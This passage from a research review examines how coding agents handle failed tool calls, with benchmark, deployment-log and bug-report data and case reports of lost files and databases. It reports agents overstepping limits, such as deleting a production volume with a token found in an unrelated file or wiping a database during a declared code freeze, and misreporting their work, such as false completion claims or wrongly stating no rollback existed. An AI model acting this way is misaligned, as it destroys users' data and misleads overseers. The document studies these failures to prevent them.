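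Shen and colleagues defined lock-in more strictly than Zhao and colleagues did, requiring enough failed restarts to be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. That point came a median of 6 steps after the largest drop, so the window for repair may be longer than one step. But the two studies used different agents, tasks and definitions. The restarts also covered only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so they excluded tasks that it always failed, where there was no chance of success to lose.

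### How often agents correct individual errors

Agents appear to recover more often when errors are counted one at a time. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested three agents on turning designs from Figma, a design program, into working web pages. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A pipeline using a language model found 590 errors in 96 runs, and the agents corrected 415 of them, or 70.3%.

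Tool call failures, which include timeouts, missing files and denied permissions, made up 71% of the errors. Agents corrected 66.3% of these failures. They did much better with syntax, type and build errors, for which a compiler or similar program typically reports the problem and its location. They fixed 47 of those 51 errors, and more than 85% of each type. They fixed 17% of configuration errors, which came with ambiguous signals.

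Gupta and Chandwani conclude that error message quality determines whether an agent can recover. That is plausible, but the 17% is one correction out of six. Compiler errors may also be easier to fix whatever the message says, because the fault is usually in code the agent has just written. Experiments that change only the wording of an error message are a more direct test of the idea.

They also credit the recoveries to structured feedback from automatic checks, but their own numbers fit this explanation poorly. Claude Code and Gemini CLI received this feedback after each preview of the page. Codex had no equivalent mechanism and saw only the raw output, yet it corrected the largest share of its errors, 74.0%, against 71.1% for Claude Code and 63.6% for Gemini CLI. An agent that corrects most of its errors can still fail to deliver a page because of those that remain. Codex deployed a page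 in 21 of its 34 runs, while Gemini CLI, with the lowest correction rate, did so in all 30.

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors, and failed runs averaged 2.71. Agents corrected 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% in failed ones. The company concludes that recovery separates success from failure. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells datasets and training environments, which it offers at the end of the article. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the labels.

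The gap is partly a matter of definition, since a run can hardly succeed without getting past the errors that block it. Failed runs averaged 2.71 errors each, and the agents corrected 73.5% of them, which leaves about 0.7 uncorrected errors per run. At least a quarter of the failed runs must therefore have had no uncorrected errors and failed for another reason, such as a wrong solution that produced no error.

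*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports similar rates of API, curl and shell errors in successful and failed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed the tasks on ServiceNow, a business software platform, and 97.3% of its tool calls were web requests made with curl.

How often agents recover depends on the type of error. In Snorkel AI's data, they corrected 85% of errors in how they invoked commands, the most common category, which they can fix by rewriting the command. They corrected only 35% of network errors, which they often have no way to repair. When a hostname did not resolve, they recovered in 16% of 38 cases.

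A high recovery rate can also hide poor fixes. Snorkel AI reports 93% recovery from an error that Python's package installer gives when the operating system manages the installed packages. The typical fix it lists is to add the flag `--break-system-packages`, which installs the package anyway. This is harmless in a throwaway container, but on someone's laptop it can damage the system's own Python tools. The usual advice is to install the package in a separate environment instead.

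Agents can also move past an error without fixing it. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied calls that make a false assumption about the environment, such as that a file exists, a Python module is installed or the tool accepts a particular argument. In 4,398 bug-fixing runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness from 2024, human annotators confirmed 9,595 such calls, about 8% of the total. They appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

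Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 of these episodes to see whether the agent later ran the intended command correctly. When it did, it took a median of 3 steps. In 30.3% of the episodes, the agent never retried, carried on for a median of 18 more steps, and the run failed. Newer models may be better at recovering. When Mehtiyev and colleagues sent Claude 5.5 agents to outdated paths, the agents nearly always found the right place, though that was a much narrower test.

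Agents can recover from an error without noticing it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors made by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, and in 172 of those cases the annotators found no point at which the agent recognised the mistake. It carried on with the task and the problem went away. These were not coding agents, but the finding suggests that not every recovery is evidence of good diagnosis.

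### Errors in API calls, shell commands and file tools

When an agent does not know an API, documentation can prevent errors that retrying would not fix. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents wrote their own code to call each service. Their pass rate was 7.0 percentage points higher when they had the relevant documentation.

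Documentation had the clearest benefit on a feature that most of the models could not have seen in training. In July 2025, Box, a file-storage service, opened an API for "hubs" (shared collections of files). Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on hub tasks and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks.

In one hub task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no documentation and tried an older feature called Collections. The service returned an empty value, and a further check showed only a "Favorites" collection, but the agent reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it called the right endpoint (the address for a particular operation) and completed the task. In the terms Zhao and colleagues use, the first mistake was a knowledge gap. The false report was a different kind of failure, because the agent had evidence that the call had not worked.

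Pysklo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the errors in 4,032 of the runs. No run in which the agent chose the wrong endpoint passed, with or without documentation. Agents recovered most often from errors in the format or code of a call, at a rate of 54.8% with documentation.

The labels also cover how agents responded to failed calls. For eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent repeated a failed call unchanged scored 11 to 36 points lower than its other runs. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value scored higher for nearly every model. Pysklo and colleagues warn that hard tasks may cause both the repeated calls and the low scores. The pattern may also not hold for live services, where some errors are transient.

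*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that shell commands and file tools fail for different reasons. The study gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 40 personal-assistant tasks involving files, email, calendars and a terminal. Of the failed shell calls, 53.3% had a faulty command or script and 27.3% pointed to a missing file or other resource. Of the failed file-tool calls, 59.5% involved something missing and 33.3% were errors inside the tool. Checking that a path exists before each call would therefore help more with file tools than with the shell.

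Liang and colleagues also report "tool failure" in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass, but they count any missing, incomplete or misplaced change to a calendar, mailbox or similar tool. An agent that forgets to create an appointment therefore has a tool failure even if every call it made worked. This definition explains why the figure seems to contradict the evidence that failed runs have few uncorrected errors.

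Liang and colleagues' results show why it is worth directly checking the changes an agent makes in an application. When two of the models only had to write down the changes they would make, their scores rose by 5 to 7 points. Part of the rise came from runs in which the agent described the right change but failed to make it in the real application. The study is small, with one scored run per model and task, and the models' reasoning was turned off, so its failure rates may not match ordinary use.

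### What has changed with current models

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. In the study, 28 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, each rewrote 30 numerical programs to run on graphics processors. Another language model then listed the errors in all 840 sessions and how the agent responded to each. It found 6,927 errors, an average of 8.2 per session.

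The models almost never overlooked compiler errors or failed tools. Closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, ignored or missed 1.5% of these errors, and open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, 2.3%. For performance errors, the rates rose to 9% for closed models and 34% for open-weight models. These errors include a new version that runs slower than the old one, a benchmark that silently failed to start, and a theory that the agent's own measurements contradict. Zhang and colleagues point out that a compiler error stops the work, while an agent has to look for a bad measurement.

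The same distinction between loud and quiet failures appears here in models about a year newer than those tested on Terminal-Bench. The percentages suggest that explicit errors have become a smaller part of the problem, at least for the strongest models. They are not comparable with Zhao and colleagues' figures, because an agent can notice an error and still fail to fix it.

Older kinds of failure still occur, however. Five sessions with Gemini 4 models hung on a test program that the agent had written. Four of the five were with Neon, which had the best overall performance in the study. Zhang and colleagues had to stop each session and tell the agent to add a timeout.

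## What records from deployed agents show

Records from deployed agents include usage logs, published chat histories and bug reports. They cover ordinary work, often on private code, with a person who can interrupt the agent. In benchmark runs, researchers choose the tasks and nobody steps in when the agent goes wrong. Tool failures look common in some deployment records and rare in others, mostly because each record measures something different.

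### Sampled traffic at Meta

Nanda and colleagues measured how often their three classes of misbehaviour occur at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside the editor Visual Studio Code. They took a random sample of real sessions from five consecutive weeks and had Claude Sonnet 4 check each trajectory for each kind of misbehaviour. Its prompts included complaints from real users as examples. It found tool call failures in 6,001 trajectories, or 14.02%, and misbehaviour of some kind in 29.2%. (The paper gives the sample size as both 42,920 and 42,807. The percentages fit the smaller number.)

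The team set a precision target of at least 80%, meaning that at least four in five flagged trajectories should have the problem. At exactly 80%, about 1,200 of the 6,001 would be false alarms. But a precision target does not limit how many failures the classifier misses. The true rate would be about 22% if it caught half of the real cases, and about 11% if it caught nearly all of them.

Because this class covers only failures that the agent repeats or ignores, more than 14% of runs must include at least one failed call. A classifier that reads the trajectory can catch a quiet failure only if the conversation contains some sign of it.

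Nanda and colleagues found no significant difference in how often tool calls failed with two models, at 10.99% of trajectories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.08% with Claude Opus 4.5 (p = 0.878). Opus did better at following instructions, with failures in 13.19% of trajectories against 18.69% for Sonnet, but it got stuck in loops more often. The tool call failure rates may be similar because Meta's agent relies on many internal tools that were probably not in either model's training data. Both models are about a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

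### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted problems from the developer's perspective in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files, which some developers publish on GitHub along with their code. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers who opted in to logging.

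The researchers counted a "misalignment episode" only where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more of seven symptoms.

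Operational execution errors were the rarest symptom, at 2.87% of episodes. This category covers malformed commands, wrong paths, commands meant for another operating system, and test runs aimed at the wrong target. The share was 4.32% for command-line agents and 2.09% for agents inside an editor. In one session, a developer asked the agent to deploy the latest code to production. The agent joined two commands with `&&`, which that version of PowerShell, a Windows shell, does not accept. After the developer relayed the error message, the agent ran the commands separately.

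The 2.87% amounts to about 460 episodes, or one for every 44 sessions. It is low partly because the study counts episodes in which a developer objected, and most failed calls probably never led to a complaint. When an agent reads "command not found" and corrects the command on its next call, the developer usually has no reason to complain.

Tang and colleagues also report that agents corrected 20.21% of the operational errors themselves, compared with 2.99% for all symptoms combined. They attribute the higher rate to the shell often reporting such errors immediately. The 20.21% must be a share of the few episodes whose resolution is visible in the chat, because the whole dataset contains only about 45 self-corrected episodes of any kind.

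Operational errors also tended to recur within a repository. When one session had an operational error and the next had any misalignment, the next was about four times as likely as usual to include another operational error. This is consistent with the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, in which agents worked around an outdated instruction but never corrected the file.

The number of misalignment episodes per user message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026, with a fitted slope that implies a total drop of about 0.12. Some of this may reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common late in the period and had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 for sessions in an editor. But even a complete switch from editor to command-line sessions would lower the rate by only about 0.08, so agents probably improved as well, or developers learned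 to use them better.

The share of operational errors among all episodes showed no significant trend. Since the total was falling, complaints about these errors probably became rarer at about the same pace as complaints overall.

Tang and colleagues probably counted some silent tool failures as "inaccurate self-reporting", which they found in 22.58% of episodes. In such an episode, an agent might say that an upload or a deployment had worked, and the developer would then find that it hadn't. The agent may have ignored an error, or the tool may have reported success. For about 48% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause from the log. The study also misses problems that developers fixed by hand without mentioning them.

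### Bugs in the harness

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) examines bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers began with 6,051 closed GitHub issues labelled as bugs, up to 12 December 2025. Two of them independently read the reports, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.82), and removed duplicates, test entries, and reports about obsolete features or problems that users had caused by misusing or misconfiguring the tool. That left 3,864 bugs, 2,343 of them in Claude Code.

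The team developed its categories from 200 reports per tool and then applied them to the rest. Each bug got one symptom and one root cause, among other labels. Four of the 16 symptom categories are the most relevant to tool use:

| Symptom | Share of bugs | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| API and server communication | 18.3% | Error status codes (10.4%), stalled connections (3.2%) |
| Terminal experience | 14.0% | Display glitches (5.1%), ignored or misread keys (4.9%) |
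| Command execution | 12.7% | Commands that hang (5.6%), unavailable commands (3.2%) |
| Code and file operations | 7.3% | Edits missing or in the wrong file (3.1%), wrong paths (1.6%) |

Only the last two rows consist mainly of tool failures, and together they make up 20% of the bugs. Most of the terminal problems affect what the user sees or types. The API row appears to include requests to the model's provider, where an expired login or a usage limit stops the agent before it can call any tool.

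Zhang and colleagues also recorded which part of the program each bug affected. They placed 37.6% of the bugs in the layer that checks and dispatches tool calls and 25% in the layer that runs commands. These shares are higher than the symptom figures because a fault in either layer can appear to the user as a different problem, such as a misleading message.

API and integration errors were the largest group of root causes, at 21.4%, including requests that an API rejected as badly structured (8.4%) and missing or expired credentials (6.3%). Configuration and setup problems, such as misconfigured tools, wrong paths and missing environment variables, accounted for another 15.9%. These figures exclude users' own configuration mistakes, so configuration problems are presumably more common in practice.

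Zhang and colleagues traced only 10.0% of the bugs to the model's behaviour and concluded that most come from ordinary engineering problems. That is probably right for bugs in these programs, but it doesn't show that models cause few failures. As they acknowledge, users rarely report a model's wrong output as a bug. Someone who gets a bad patch is more likely to ask the agent to try again.

Quiet failures reach a bug tracker only after somebody notices them. In 45 reports (1.2%), the agent claimed to have carried out an action it had not. Another 151 (3.9%) concerned messages that misreported what had happened. Bug reports also cannot show how often anything fails, because nobody files a report when a command works.

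### Which commands agents run

The best starting point for estimating a failure rate per call is a log of every call. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington published such a log in *TraceLab*, drawn from everyday use of Claude Code and Codex by 43 developers. The researchers built it to study how to run models efficiently. The collection on the SyFI TraceLab website has since grown to 743,819 tool calls by 52 users, dated from September 2025 to July 2026.

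SyFI TraceLab reports that 73.4% of the tool calls execute commands, 10.4% write or edit files, and 9.3% read or search them. The 73.4% seems to include calls that wait for a running command or send it input. Calls that start a new shell command make up 56.9%.

Most of the programs in those commands search or print text. In its breakdown, SyFI TraceLab lists `echo` first, at 18.1% of all program runs, then `grep` (10.1%), `sed` (9.1%) and `head` (6.4%). Agents often use `echo` to print labels between results. The two harnesses differ a good deal:

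| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per shell call, on average | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Shell calls that run several programs | 84.2% | 28.7% |
| Most frequent programs | `echo`, `grep`, `head` | `sed`, Python scripts, `rg` |

Piping a command's output through `head` or `tail` can hide its exit code. These two programs make up 13.6% of program runs in Claude Code's shell calls, or about three runs for every four calls. Many of these runs are harmless, such as printing the start of a file.

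SyFI TraceLab counts errors using the harness's `is_error` flag. It publishes error rates for each tool in a data file, but its written analysis gives no overall rate. In that analysis, two Claude Code tools, `ExitPlanMode` and `AskUserQuestion`, fail far more often than the heavily used ones. The agent uses the first to ask the user to approve a plan and the second to ask the user a question, so many of these errors may be users declining.

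The flag misses any failure that the harness treats as a success. Outside researchers can't look for these failures because the public version leaves out the text of commands and results to protect privacy. It keeps the names of common programs, the timings and the lengths.

### Quiet failures in production

Even a full log may not show a silent failure, because it records the command the model wrote, not the one that ran. A shell command passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them may alter it. On Windows, for example, `console.log("test")` can lose its quotation marks and arrive as `console.log(test)`.

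Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often shell commands change before they reach the program meant to receive them. They collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows for six developers at one company. They then replayed recorded commands through the same launch steps, with a program at the end that only reported what it received. Of the collected calls, 11,982 were at risk of being changed because they contained code, special characters or long text. In the replay, 1,199 of these changed before reaching the program, which is 10.0% of the calls at risk and 2.5% of all calls.

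Claude Code's Bash tool sometimes cut off the end of a long command, which then failed with a visible error. It also merged doubled backslashes into single ones, which can change the meaning of a path or a search pattern. In 535 of 663 such cases (80.7%), the wrong command ran and the agent saw no error.

Of 426 calls that ended in a Bash or Python parse error, 306 had been correct when the model wrote them. The error messages still indicated a mistake in the agent's text, so anyone judging these runs from the log alone would probably blame the model. Agents recovered from 162 of these 306 failures by retrying, which took 2 to 8 steps. They retried and then gave up on another 30, and never retried the remaining 114.

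Whether commands reach the shell unchanged depends heavily on the platform. On Linux, Yang and colleagues found no altered commands in more than 160,000 Codex calls, because Codex passes the whole command to the shell as one argument. Some harnesses that type commands into a terminal or rewrite them first did alter commands on Linux.

Commands that stop to ask a question can also fail without reporting an error. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, tested eight harnesses and found that seven close a command's input when no terminal is attached. A program that asks "Are you sure?" then gets no answer and may use its default. The researchers ran 156 such commands with closed input, and 18 (11.5%) exited with 0 without doing what was requested. For example, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused containers and other unused data, deleted nothing, and `rm -i` left the file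 in place. The commands were chosen because they ask questions, so the 11.5% figure doesn't show how often agents meet the problem.

The same team examined production logs from 107 Claude Code sessions. Only 81 of 52,953 shell calls, about 0.15%, hit a time limit. At least 27 of those were loops that the agent had written to wait for a build or another job to finish. But agents issued 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still running, so they were uncertain about running commands much more often than they hit timeouts.

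### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Suppose agents make 5,000 tool calls in 100 sessions, and 250 fail. The agents fix most of the failures immediately, but in 12 sessions they repeat or ignore one. Developers raise 80 objections, two of which concern a malformed command. One developer files a bug report.

In this example, 5% of calls fail, 12% of sessions are affected, and two of the 80 complaints (2.5%) are about operational errors, in both cases malformed commands. If the agents become better at following instructions and total complaints fall to 40, but those two remain, operational errors make up 5% of complaints even though the tools work no better or worse than before.

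The published figures differ in the same way:

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Windows shell calls | Calls with a parser or quoting error | All shell calls | 1.5% | Other errors, and altered calls that ran without one |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trajectories where the agent repeats or ignores a tool failure | All sampled trajectories | 14.02% | Failures fixed at once, and most quiet ones |
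| Tang and colleagues | Episodes with an operational error | Episodes where a developer objected | 2.87% | Anything the developer didn't notice or mention |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bugs with a command execution symptom | Closed, confirmed bug reports | 12.7% | Unreported problems, and all successful use |

Converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how many calls a session contains, how failures cluster within sessions and how often people complain. The same applies to benchmark results. Tool call failures made up 71% of the errors that Gupta and Chandwani counted, but 2.87% of the episodes in the study of developer sessions. Both figures can be accurate, because an agent may fix many failed calls itself, while the developer objects only to the finished work.

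## Reported cases of lost files and databases

In the records from deployed agents, a wiped database would count as one bad session among tens of thousands, but case reports describe such sessions in detail. Most of these reports come from the person who lost the data, and in some of the worst cases that person's account is the only evidence. News coverage also tends not to distinguish between the agent's mistake, the permission that let the mistake do damage, and the state of the backups.

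### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI on Windows. Gupta is a product lead at the security company Cyware and, as Slashdot quotes him, a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding". He asked the agent to rename the folder it was in and move the files there to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". A Hacker News discussion of his post, which frontpage reproduces, gives the main steps:

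1. The agent ran `mkdir` to create the new folder beside the current one.
2. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move everything there.
3. It found subfolders still in the old place, because `*` had matched only files, and tried to move them individually.
4. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. The agent searched too, then announced that it had lost his data.

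Gupta argues that `mkdir` failed and the agent didn't notice. Without a folder of that name, Windows would have treated the destination as a file name, so each file would have replaced the one before. He wrote this analysis with the help of AI and said he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works.

Some commenters disputed this account. One said that `move` fails in such a case with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another pointed out that the last file should have survived under the missing folder's name, but the command output showed no such file. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

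The case supports the conclusion that the agent kept moving files without confirming that their destination existed. Checking may have been difficult, since the agent wrote that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Gupta had set up a separate folder for his experiments, which limited the damage, but he did not get the files back.

### Claude Code and 48,218 files

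The only evidence for the September 2026 case is one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. A person watching would have had little time to save much.

The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's article, adds that the agent completed most of its tasks. While rebuilding a testing environment, however, it encountered junctions, which are Windows pointers from one folder to another. Properly deleting a junction removes only the pointer. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to.

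The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the file history. The developer could have restored the files from a copy of the repository on another machine, but none existed. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

The mechanism is credible because symbolic links pose the same risk. The number of files and the cause are less certain. SC Media UK's version adds no independent evidence, and its summary includes no reply from Anthropic.

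### A live database used as a scratch one

Claude Opus 5 emptied the database of a personal website on 28 July 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The owner said on Reddit that it happened within ten minutes of trying Claude Code. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the owner had connected the agent directly to the live database on Supabase. The agent could run commands and fix problems in the database's structure without asking.

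The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database changes, and ran `prisma migrate diff` with `--shadow-database-url` set to the live database's address. For some comparisons, Prisma has to replay the project's past changes, called migrations, in a scratch copy called the shadow database, so the command is less harmless than the word `diff` suggests. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, by Prisma's Madden (2026), explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt.

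Prisma therefore cleared the live database and started rebuilding its structure from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its records of users, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, were not recreated because the old migrations didn't include them.

A few minutes later, the agent interrupted its routine updates to say that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the owner that the database was destroyed. The owner recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

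Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one. The command is equally consistent with the agent knowing the database was live but not knowing that Prisma would wipe it. A clear label on the production database would help prevent only the first mistake.

Another report shows that this mistake isn't limited to one agent or one host. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, Railway customer azarapersi describes running the same command with the same wrong address, apparently by hand. The database went from 66 applied migrations to no tables.

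Madden argues that losses like these are failures of the tool, not the agent. He is promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database or reset command, but his account of the mechanism is easier to believe because he is admitting a problem with Prisma's own earlier versions.

### PocketOS and the Railway token

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. This is the best documented of the five cases, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab wrote Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

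Crane was using Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the task. According to both accounts, it next sent a single `curl` request to Railway's API that called `volumeDelete` with the ID of a storage volume. The request did not specify an environment, and the volume held production data. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, and Crane says it took nine seconds.

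Crane and Abdelwahab describe the token differently. Crane says the company had created it only to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, and had no warning that it could delete volumes. In his view, Railway had no scoped tokens, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab calls it an account-scoped token, the broadest kind, and says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be further limited to one environment.

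Both descriptions can be true of the same token, because Crane describes what he made it for and Abdelwahab describes what it could do. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have stopped this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where they work, not which actions they allow, and Crane wanted one that could only change domains.

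Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed that Railway had deleted them along with the volume, and he quoted the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. He restored the newest copy he could use, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, but he doesn't say which copy it used. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the loss.

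Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the incident Railway added the same delay to its API.

Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails against destructive commands. The Daily WTF objects that Cursor promises less than Crane suggests. For outside tools connected through MCP, Cursor protects users by asking for human approval, which they can turn off by adding the tool to an allowlist. That objection doesn't quite apply here, because the agent called Railway with `curl` from a shell rather than through MCP. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command.

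### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He had declared a code freeze, and his instruction file told the agent to make no more changes without permission. On 18 July he reported on X that the agent had deleted the production database.

Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* identifies the command only as a database push. Such commands change a database to match the structure defined in the code. Madden notes that they can delete any data that no longer fits, and that toolmakers intend them for development. The agent said it had "panicked", but nobody has established why it ran the command during a freeze.

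In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". The agent had access to live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction in a text file. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and SFist (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025).

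The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. He wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Hackaday's article wrongly states that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollbacks as reverting database changes.

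A less persistent user would have faced the greatest risk after the deletion, when believing the agent could have led them to abandon data that was still recoverable or overwrite it.

### Why the agents' apologies are weak evidence

Four of the five agents produced some admission of fault, and headlines relied heavily on these admissions. Crane presents his agent's "confession" as proof that the agent knew the safety rules and broke them. In the confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

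The agent's explanation may be correct, but the agent wrote it after the loss, when asked why it had done it. The Daily WTF remarks that a model will confess to almost anything if asked the right way, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers that part of the story came from the chatbot. The rule the agent quoted also fits badly, because it began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and `volumeDelete` isn't a Git command.

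People in the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's case disagreed about whether it is worth asking an agent to explain its actions. One argued that the model can often make a useful guess because it can reread the whole session, including output the user may never have seen. Another replied that a model given an invented history will also explain steps it never took.

When an agent explains a failure, its claims about the system, such as "the tables are empty" or "no rollback exists", can be checked, and the Replit case shows why they should be. The command it ran is much better evidence than its claim to have panicked or guessed, which can't be checked in the same way.

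Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* is a better model for an investigation. The team read every database workflow in its automated deployment system and found that the production pipeline could run only two safe Prisma commands, which ruled out the obvious explanation. It then traced the loss to an agent session in a separate working copy of the project, where a `.env` file contained the production database's address. The agent had not searched for production credentials. AI also helped with this diagnosis, but another engineer could confirm it by opening the same files.

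### What let a mistake become a loss

| Case | Mistake | Access that made it harmful | Backups and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Assumed that a new folder existed | Could move the user's original files | No usable copy; files not recovered |
| Claude Code, junctions | Treated pointers as ordinary folders | Could delete through them into the live project | Git history damaged and no remote copy; no recovery reported |
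| Claude Opus 5 | Gave Prisma the live database as its scratch one | Full write access to production | Partial backups; most content restored or rebuilt |
| PocketOS | May have assumed the deletion affected only staging | Account-wide token in a file it could read | Old backup first, then full recovery by Railway |
| Replit | Unknown | Development agent could change production data | Rollback worked, although the agent had ruled it out |

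The mistakes differ a good deal, and some are hard to foresee, but the access problems are more alike. In all three database cases, the agent was doing development work and could reach production data. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code can ask for permission before certain actions, but that some programmers let it act alone to save time.

Recovery depended mostly on whether a copy of the data had survived the agent's command. Lemkin and Crane got their data back because the hosting company still had it. The command that deleted the Claude Code user's files could also delete the Git history meant to protect them.

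Shorter reports describe the same pattern with simpler commands. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* recounts how a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The log showed `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in which the last item is the user's entire home directory. Docker, which sells tools for isolating programs, describes a variant from November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the unquoted `~` with the path of the home directory before `rm` ran.

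In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports losing about 240 GB of data after asking the agent to move some source code to a second drive. The user had earlier remapped Windows folders such as Downloads and Documents to that drive.

### How often this happens

These reports are good evidence that certain mechanisms of data loss exist. One credible account of Prisma wiping a live database is enough to justify a safeguard, particularly when the toolmaker confirms how it happens. The reports also show how much can be lost, from a folder of experiments to three months of a company's bookings.

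Reported cases, like bug reports, give almost no information about frequency. Ten widely shared cases in a year could mean ten losses or ten thousand. A deletion that somebody undoes in a minute rarely becomes news. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter posted a session in which Claude deleted a source file, noticed the mistake and restored the file with a version-control command. The recovery worked because the user had told the agent to commit its changes after every command.

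Counting articles overstates the number of cases because several articles can cover the same one. TechRadar and SC Media UK describe the same deleted post, and the three reports filed under Incident 1676 all concern one Reddit user's database. Retellings also introduce errors. For example, Mallett wrongly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor.

The five cases are also not enough to rank the agents. Claude models appear in three of them, but that could reflect how many people use Claude. A comparison would need the number of sessions for each agent and the permissions and backups its users had.

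## Experiments that make tools fail on purpose

In fault injection, researchers give an agent a task, make a tool fail at a chosen point, and compare the outcome with runs in which every tool works. Unlike a case report, this can show what the agent would have done if the tool had worked. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, explains that fault injection is useful because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system.

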